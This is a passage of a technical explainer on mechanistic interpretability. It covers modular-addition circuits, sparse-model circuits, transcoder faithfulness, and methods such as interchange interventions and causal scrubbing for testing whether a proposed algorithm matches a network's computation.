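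Restricting only where the head reads left 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes left 81.1%, so most of the missing 23.1% is output of some other kind. The test of where the head reads was also easier, because its 5% filter uses the model's actual predictions instead of the head's QK matrix. A stricter version based on the weights recovered less. The 76.9% result therefore supports the claim that head 10.7 suppresses tokens the model is about to repeat more strongly than it supports the account of how the head detects them.

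### Modular addition

Head 10.7 is one of 144 heads. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole computation of a much smaller network.

The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 make 37. A one-layer transformer with 4 attention heads and 512 MLP neurons learned the task from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, then got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

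The proposed algorithm treats numbers as angles. Let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for a whole number $k$, the *frequency*.

1. The embedding turns $a$ into the cosine and sine of the angle $\alpha=w_k a$, and $b$ into those of the angle $\beta=w_k b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\begin{aligned}\cos(\alpha+\beta) &= \cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\\ \sin(\alpha+\beta) &= \sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.\end{aligned}$$

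3. For every candidate answer $c$, with the angle $\gamma=w_k c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma+\sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

and add up the results for several frequencies.

The last cosine is 1 if $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network uses five frequencies, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

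The first evidence came from a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embedding matrix had appreciable weight on only six, including the five above.

Combining the weights with the activations gave stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues multiplied out the matrix that leads from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it with an error under 0.55% of its size. Each wave is paired with a direction in the space of neuron activations, so the weights imply that the network multiplies the activation along one of these directions by $\cos(w_{14}c)$. For step 3 to hold, the activation along that direction must be $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$, up to a scale factor. The measured activation was $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$ with a coefficient of 44.6 and $\sin\alpha\sin\beta$ with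 a coefficient of −43.6 (taking the angles for $k=14$), plus small remainders. This is very nearly a multiple of the first identity in step 2. Across all ten directions, the predicted cosine or sine explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

Individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Neurons tuned to a frequency contributed only to the output waves of that frequency.

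Finally, Nanda and colleagues ablated waves instead of heads or neurons. The intact network had a test loss of $2.4\times10^{-7}$, compared with 4.73 for uniform guessing.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | up 3% |
| Reduce the neurons to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ terms | down 77% |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the logits | down 70% |
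| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | down 50% |
| Remove only those ten directions | up to 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, and without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. The improvements from discarding the other parts matter little in themselves, since the network was already almost perfect, but they show that those parts weren't contributing to the answers.

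The structural work made these ablations possible by identifying which directions to remove. Ablating neurons one by one would have revealed little, because each wave is spread over dozens of them. The same method has since worked on a quite different network, an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities inside that model.

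The choice of waves matters, though. Networks can also learn modular *multiplication*, and for several years their weights looked disordered, with every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers using the wrong Fourier transform. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which equals 5 modulo 7. With a transform suited to the exponents, the embedding again had only a few frequencies, which showed that the network was multiplying by adding exponents. Failing to find structure is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

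### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is now known as the *clock* because it adds angles as a clock hand does. There are other ways to add on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both networks reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles.

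Step 2 of the clock multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. Ordinary attention can do this, because an attention weight that depends on one number multiplies a value that depends on the other. Fixed attention can only add the two vectors. Halving the sum gives the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\cdot\Big(\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\big),\ \sin\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\big)\Big).$$

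All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is near. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence *pizza*. The angle here is half what the output weights need. An MLP layer can double it by using absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The two algorithms end with these logits for each frequency:

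$$Q^{\text{clock}}_{abc}=\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),\qquad Q^{\text{pizza}}_{abc}=\Big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\Big|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish them, even though their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

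Zhong and colleagues turned the difference into two measures. *Gradient symmetricity* asks whether the two inputs affect a logit in the same way:

$$s_g=\operatorname{mean}_{S}\ \frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}.$$

Here $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, the fraction is their cosine similarity, and $S$ is a sample of inputs and candidate answers. In a pizza, the logits depend only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical. In a clock, the gradient for $a$ depends on $b$ and vice versa, so they generally differ.

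*Distance irrelevance* uses the logits of the right answers, $L_{a,b}$. It divides their average spread among pairs with the same difference $d$ by their spread over all pairs:

$$q=\frac{\tfrac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\operatorname{std}_i(L_{i,i+d})}{\operatorname{std}_{i,j}(L_{i,j})},$$

where $p$ is the modulus. It is low if the difference between the inputs accounts for most of the variation, as the pizza formula implies.

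| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm | pizza | clock |

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between $a$ and $b$, as the pizza formula predicts. When they reduced the ordinary network in the same way, its accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

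No test of right and wrong answers could have separated these networks. Distance irrelevance does separate them, and it is calculated entirely from logits. But nobody would have thought to sort the logits by $a-b$ without first working out the two formulas through structural analysis.

Two of the results also give reason for caution about relying on a good fit. Circular embeddings, the first evidence for the clock algorithm, are equally evidence for the pizza algorithm. On single circles of the pizza network, the *clock* formula still explained about 75% of the variance in the logits, which might have seemed like decent support without the pizza formula's 99% for comparison.

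The division into two algorithms is too simple. Zhong and colleagues also trained many one-layer transformers with intermediate amounts of attention, and only 34% of those with perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings. The rest used other arrangements, such as lines, that they did not analyse in detail. Later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looked for a single abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. If one exists, clock and pizza would be two implementations of it, and whether two networks "do the same thing" would depend on the level of detail in the claim.

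### Circuits small enough to read

Modular addition has a known mathematical structure, which is rare. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make networks easier to understand by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

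They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well.

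The smallest circuits can be explained in a paragraph. One such circuit lets the model close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single weight. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation on both kinds of opening quote, and another has a positive activation on double quotes and a negative one on single quotes. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

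Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, tracks whether a list is nested inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. A long nested list should therefore dilute the signal until the model produces one closing bracket too few, and a stray open bracket in an earlier comment can make it produce one too many. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the complete model, and both errors occurred. Dilution also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the test inputs were unlike those used to find the circuit and a wrong account would be unlikely to predict the failures by luck.

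Gao and colleagues also deleted the circuits and kept the rest of the model, which severely damaged performance on the tasks. So the circuits are both sufficient and necessary under this kind of ablation. There are several reservations:

- They worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.
- In the bracket circuit, they removed some apparently redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate.
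- They write in an appendix that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that swaps activations the explanation treats as equivalent.

The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of leading systems. For this reason, the team also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. They call these results preliminary. This method also finds the circuit in the sparse model rather than in the dense model that researchers want to explain.

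### When the circuit belongs to a replacement model

Much recent work on large models takes this indirect route. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network trained to predict the layers' outputs from features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later ones. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, and for a given prompt their effects on one another are simple enough to draw as an *attribution graph*. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to a later feature $t$, where $w_{s\to t}$ sums over the paths between them.

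For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued it with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and those features lead to one that promotes "DAG".

Run on its own, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues make its outputs match the original's exactly. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model and add a correction at each step for the transcoder's error on that prompt. Any set of features would match with suitable corrections, so the agreement is not evidence about mechanism. They also note that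 the two models may use different mechanisms.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph also shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended where it did. For example, "National" has almost no influence in the "DAG" graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through attention.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a minimal example of a transcoder that matches the outputs by the wrong mechanism. The original model computes the absolute value of each input separately, as $\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns exactly this computation. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, many times in the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that recognises this input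 and produces all three outputs at once, although the original model still computes them separately. This happens because training rewards the transcoder for keeping few features active, and the new feature replaces three.

Suppose the new feature adds $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to each of the first three outputs, and the ordinary features stay silent on the repeated input. On that input, the feature gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If $x_1$ rises to 1.1, the original model gives 1.1, 1, 1, but the transcoder gives 1.1, 1.1, 1.1. Testing a small change to the input therefore reveals a difference that comparing outputs on the repeated input alone would miss.

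As a remedy, Olah proposes penalising the transcoder when its *Jacobian*, the table of how much each output changes with each input, differs from the original's. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, though a few other features remained slightly wrong. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary, and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real models, where many features share neurons.

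More recently, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined the kind of transcoder used to build attribution graphs, using a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can turn a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step computations with the same outputs. Because its features can write directly to all later layers, a graph may show parallel shortcuts where the model computes in sequence.

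The toy models show that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often they happen in language models. Researchers can check for them by intervening on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed the model's activations along the direction of a feature and compared the effects with those implied by the attribution graph. The two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. Without such a check, an attribution graph is best treated as a hypothesis about the model.

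### Unused structure and overconfident names

Even when researchers read the original model's weights, some of what they read may contribute little to its output. Nanda and colleagues' embedding contained six frequencies, but later layers made significant use of only five. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had six circles in its embedding. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three gave 16.7% and played little part in the predictions. The embedding alone could not have shown this difference. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the weaker three were left over from an earlier stage of training.

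Ablation can tell them apart, though self-repair may make its results misleading. Mechanistic Validity points out that agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two kinds of ablation, because the two methods fail for different reasons.

A name based on one kind of input can also be too narrow. Before *Copy Suppression*, researchers called head 10.7 a "negative name mover" because they had found it in sentences about Mary and John. Others had called heads of this kind "anti-induction" heads because they work against the continuation of a repeated sequence. Both names fit the inputs researchers had studied, but on ordinary text the head suppresses many kinds of repeated words, such as "Adobe" and "Beijing". McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component can look specific to a task while following a broader pattern.

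"Name Mover" deserves the same caution. A high copy score shows that a head would raise the logit of a name it attends to. The label also suggests that the head's purpose is to move names, which a test on names alone can't support. Gao and colleagues checked their labels against the full range of training data and found that some nodes kept the same meaning there and others did not. A description such as "lowers the logit of tokens that the model is about to repeat, on web text" is clumsier than a name, but it states the condition, the effect and the inputs, each of which can be shown to be wrong.

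## Testing whether the proposed computation is the one being run

An account of a circuit can describe every component correctly and still be wrong about how the components work together. To test the whole account, researchers write the proposed algorithm as a small program with named intermediate values and match each value to a part of the network. They then change a value in the program, make the matching change in the network, and compare the outputs.

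### Swapping one value

Such a program is a *causal model*. Each variable depends on earlier ones, so we can work out what the output would be if one variable had a different value. An *interchange intervention* gives a variable the value it has on another input. In the network, we do this by copying the activation of the matching part from a run on that input. If the network and the program give the same output after every such swap, the program is a *causal abstraction* of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the main theoretical paper on the subject, describes this as having the same counterfactual behaviour.

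This test uses the same operation as activation patching but is stricter, because the output has to change to the specific answer the algorithm predicts. Patching usually measures only how much the output changes.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes $(a+b)+c$, with $a+b$ stored in a unit $H$. The researcher runs the network on $(1, 2, 3)$ and replaces the activation of $H$ with its value from a run on $(4, 5, 9)$. If the hypothesis is right, $H$ now holds $4+5=9$, and the network should output $9+3=12$.

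A rival network might compute $a+(b+c)$ and store $b+c$ in $H$. It gives the right sum on every ordinary input, so no test of outputs alone can distinguish it from a network running the proposed computation. After the swap, its $H$ holds $5+9=14$, and it outputs $1+14=15$.

| | Output on (1, 2, 3) | Output on (4, 5, 9) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm $(a+b)+c$ | 6 | 18 | 12 |
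| Network storing $a+b$ in $H$ | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Network storing $b+c$ in $H$ | 6 | 18 | 15 |

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,x')}\mathbf{1}\big[\,M(x;\,H\leftarrow H(x'))=\mathcal{A}(x;\,V\leftarrow V(x'))\,\big].$$

Here $M$ is the network, $\mathcal{A}$ is the algorithm, $V$ is the variable matched to $H$, and the sum runs over $N$ pairs of inputs. The first network scores 100%. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the rival scores 6.7%, because its answer is right by coincidence whenever $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount.

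A useful set of pairs needs to include many on which the plausible rivals predict different answers. With $(4, 5, 6)$ as the second input, both networks would have output 12. If the researcher had only ever changed $b$, the rival would have scored 100%.

Collecting more ordinary inputs cannot replace these swaps. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves this for a simple image task. However many observations an auditor collects, any algorithm inferred from them alone will be wrong on at least 36% of the interventions considered for some network that fits all the observations.

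A low score is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the network uses another algorithm or only that the researcher matched the variable to the wrong part of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong matches can miss real causal structure.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation also implies which differences between inputs shouldn't matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests all of these claims at once by replacing every activation that the explanation allows it to replace and checking whether the network still performs well.

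Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two results. Component C and the third number supposedly play no part. One round of scrubbing works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes.
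2. D should carry only the answer, so pick another input at random for which the answer is yes, such as (8, 0, 4), and use it to decide what D receives.
3. On (8, 0, 4), the first number passes the check and the second fails. Pick one input for A whose first number passes, such as (9, 2, 1), and a different input for B whose second number fails, such as (1, 3, 6).
4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 9 and take everything else that A reads from a random input. Do the same for B, keeping the 3.
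5. Take C's activation from a random input.
6. Run D on this mixture and score the output against the answer for the reference input.

The experimenter repeats this many times and averages the results. If the explanation is right, the mixtures contain everything the network needs, so performance should hardly change.

Mean ablation is easier to pass than scrubbing because it changes only the components outside the circuit. It tests whether those components matter, regardless of what the ones inside compute. Two researchers who agree on a list of heads but disagree about what the heads do will therefore get the same faithfulness score. They can get different scores under scrubbing because each researcher's account permits different swaps inside the circuit. Scrubbing also makes all the swaps at once, so small errors in several parts of an account add up.

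Another reason Redwood Research uses activations from random inputs instead of averages is that the network may work properly only when C's activations are typical, even if they carry no information relevant to the task, as claimed. An activation from another input keeps all the usual properties except a connection with the current answer. An average also removes the natural variation and may be a state that the network never enters.

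The team tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On their scale, 100% is the intact network's performance and 0% is its performance when the labels are shuffled. They started with an account of what information three heads pass to the output, then specified how the heads obtain it. The score was 88% with details added about one part, 84% with details about another, and 72% with both. The most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

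Scores fall as an account becomes more specific, so a score means little without the account it belongs to. For example, the claim that every part of the network matters permits no swaps, so it scores 100%.

The method revealed more about induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier. According to the standard account, a head looks for earlier places where the preceding token matches the current one. This account recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance on the test text. Redwood Research raised that to 86% by revising the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens and to include several other routes for information.

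A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. The method treats inputs as interchangeable if a variable has the same value on them, so it can't distinguish two variables that always have the same value, such as "the repeated name" and "the subject of the last clause" in the indirect object sentences. An explanation can also score too well if it leaves out components that make the right answer less likely, such as the Negative Heads in GPT-2 small.

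Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that it had given mediocre results for the indirect object circuit. He suspects that one reason few people adopted it is that it makes their explanations look bad, and he doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. A reply to his review reports that the account of the modular addition network held up quite well under scrubbing, but that network is a toy. Even Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits fell short of full faithfulness by this standard.

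### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both test an explanation against the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that the network's intermediate results should match the explanation too. They borrow an idea from program analysis, where a simplified description of a program has to match the program at each step.

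The researcher divides the network $t$ and the explanation $h$ into $n$ steps each. Let $t_{\le i}$ be the first $i$ steps of the network, $t_{>i}$ the remaining steps, and $h_{\le i}$ the first $i$ steps of the explanation. For each step, the researcher also supplies a function $\alpha_i$ that turns the activations after step $i$ into the explanation's symbols, and a function $\gamma_i$ that turns symbols back into activations. At every step, each equation below must hold on at least a proportion $1-\epsilon$ of inputs.

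| Axiom | Equation |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ |
| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ |

For $(a+b)+c$, equivalence means that translating the network's activations after the first step gives $a+b$. Replaceability means that if a researcher works out $a+b$ by hand and translates it into an activation, the network can use that activation to finish the sum correctly.

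The prefix axioms check a chain of steps from the beginning, while the component axioms check one step at a time, starting from what the network has actually computed so far. Checking single steps isn't enough because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' evidence on modular addition resembles the component axioms but includes nothing like the prefix axioms.

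Researchers can check all four on unlabelled inputs by counting how often each equation fails and computing a binomial confidence interval for the failure rate. Palumbo and colleagues did this for the modular addition network and for a new two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. The transformer is right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that it splits the formula into clauses and then tries the possible combinations of true and false (32 for five variables). They regard the axioms as necessary for a valid explanation but possibly not sufficient.

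Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the demand for matching steps *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies, layer by layer, closely match the model's own. They distinguish this from *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the model. The two networks that add three numbers are behaviourally faithful to each other, but an explanation of one would not be explanatorily faithful to the other.

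Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show that transformers can perform similarly on a task while running different algorithms. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built 100 transformers for each algorithm, and each of the 600 got at least 96% of the answers right.

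Sun and Toneva then measured how well a linear transformation turns one network's internal representations into another's, and whether this was harder between networks with different algorithms than between networks with the same one. Their score is near 1 if the representations show no difference and near 0 if they show a clear one. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with two different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and a sorting network paired with a counting network averaged 0.01. So comparing representations can separate algorithms that accuracy can't distinguish, without anyone specifying the algorithms. The evidence is clearest for these hand-built networks, where Sun and Toneva knew in advance which algorithm each one used.

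### Patching through a dormant pathway

In real networks, a variable rarely has its own unit, so researchers more often expect to find it along a *direction* in activation space, which is a fixed combination of many units. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for such a direction by training a rotation of the activation space so that swapping one or a few of the new coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

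Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that such a search can succeed by creating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has one input $x$ and three hidden units, which hold $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second could change the output but is zero on every input, so the output comes entirely from the third.

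Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, with 2 as the original input and 6 as the other, changes the hidden units from $(2, 0, 2)$ to $(4, 2, 2)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+2=6$. A correct patch of the third unit would give the same output, but here the third unit hasn't changed. The patch activated the dormant second unit because the disconnected first unit differs between the two inputs.

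Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Mover Heads a position signal that determines whether they avoid the first or the second name, and an MLP layer sits between the two groups. Wang and colleagues had found no important role for that layer, but DAS found a direction in it that appeared to carry the position signal. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed, where more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

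| What the patch replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the component that the next weight matrix maps to zero. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space are disconnected. Without this part, the direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream lost little. Makelov and colleagues accept the residual stream direction as a faithful representation, with support from further experiments.

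Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argue that a faithful representation may naturally lie partly in directions that later weights ignore, so using those directions doesn't make a patch illusory. The three-unit example gives their argument some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction play the role of the faithful one, so the labels in that example are artificial. They add, however, that in a real network such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

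The reply is right that a disconnected part does not prove an illusion, since the direction in the residual stream has one too. A mismatch with the effect of patching the whole activation does not prove one either, because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, the direction Makelov and colleagues endorse also has a larger effect than patching everything at the same site. But the evidence for an illusion in the MLP layer is stronger than either objection, because the direction there depends on its disconnected part for most of its effect, and patching the whole layer makes the model slightly better at the task.

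### Mappings that do the work themselves

Even a linear map can support two different algorithms for the same network. Suppose a network keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate units and adds them all in a single last step. Patching along the direction halfway between the units for $a$ and $b$, again from $(4, 5, 9)$ into $(1, 2, 3)$, changes the units to $(4, 5, 3)$ and the output to 12, as $(a+b)+c$ predicts. The direction halfway between the units for $b$ and $c$ passes every test of $a+(b+c)$ in the same way. Both algorithms get an IIA of 100%, but the network never computes $a+b$ or $b+c$. Both would also satisfy Palumbo and colleagues' axioms, since the researcher can choose an $\alpha$ that adds two of the units.

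More flexible maps make this problem much worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs that task. The proof mainly assumes that each layer's activations retain all the information about the input and that, for every output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly, an unrestricted map can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and return an activation that makes the network output that answer.

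Such maps are easy to find by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters against a one-variable algorithm for the indirect object task. The variable records whether the giver, whose name appears twice, was the first or second person mentioned. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every model size for models with random weights, which can't do the task. It was lower but still high for small trained models that had never learned the task.

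Memorisation of the training pairs may partly explain these maps' success. IIA fell sharply when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training data. An ordinary test set wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the maps did succeed on new sentences with familiar names.

Linear maps gave much more sensible results. They came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their score during training roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Some representations do seem to be nonlinear, and a linear map would miss them. The researchers call this a dilemma, since a restricted map may miss the computation the network runs and an unrestricted map can find one that it doesn't run.

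In November 2026, *Parasite Features* showed that linear maps aren't safe either. One test concerned two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. A natural algorithm for this has a carry variable, which the MIB benchmark treats as a plausible feature of the model. If the model has this variable, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps limited to rotations couldn't make this work reliably, but adding a linear transformation of just two dimensions was enough.

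The map turned out to combine two unrelated directions. One separates sums with a carry from sums without, and the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. Deleting both directions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it apparently doesn't need them to add, though Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage. They also used the same kind of map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B preferred a singular or a plural verb, even though gender doesn't determine verb number in English and a sensible model of English wouldn't use it that way.

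They call such a combination a *parasite feature* and prove that one exists whenever the two directions are present and the inputs are far enough apart along them. A similar result holds for rotations, under stricter conditions. This doesn't prove that the model has no carry variable, since the model may encode it nonlinearly.

### Running the same analysis on random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions with the standard analysis of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and proposes the equivalent control for neural networks, in which researchers randomise the weights, run the same analysis, and check whether it still finds the mechanism.

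The control for an interchange test is to train a new map on each of several random networks, with the same architecture, training pairs and restrictions on the map. The evidence is the gap between the real network's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and theirs. An IIA of 100% with nonlinear maps is not evidence for the proposed computation if random networks also reach 100%. A lower IIA with a linear map can be much better evidence if random networks stay near chance.

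Other baselines test narrower claims. Randomising one block of layers tests whether a result depends on what those layers learned. Examining a checkpoint from early in training, before the model could do the task, shows whether the supposed mechanism appears together with the ability.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes beating a random network as a low bar. This comparison wouldn't expose the carry-one map if the two directions exist only in trained models, and it can't distinguish between two groupings of the same sum. It does detect maps that supply the whole computation themselves. It therefore makes sense to start with the most restricted map that could work, compare it with random networks, and test it on names or numbers that weren't used to fit it. If only a more flexible map succeeds, the researcher should also check which directions it uses and whether the model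 needs them. Makelov and colleagues' check, which removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output of later weights, takes very little work for an MLP layer.

### Confidence bounds for tests in progress

All of these scores come from a sample of swaps, and researchers rarely fix the sample in advance. They look at the results after a few hundred tests, stop when the score seems convincing, or follow a failure with more tests like it. Ordinary confidence intervals are then invalid, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a run of results that look good by chance.

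Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper from July, adapts a statistical tool called a *confidence sequence*. It gives an interval after every test, with a guarantee that all of the intervals contain the true score with, say, 95% probability. The researcher can then stop at any point. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple interval for a fixed number of tests $n$ extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

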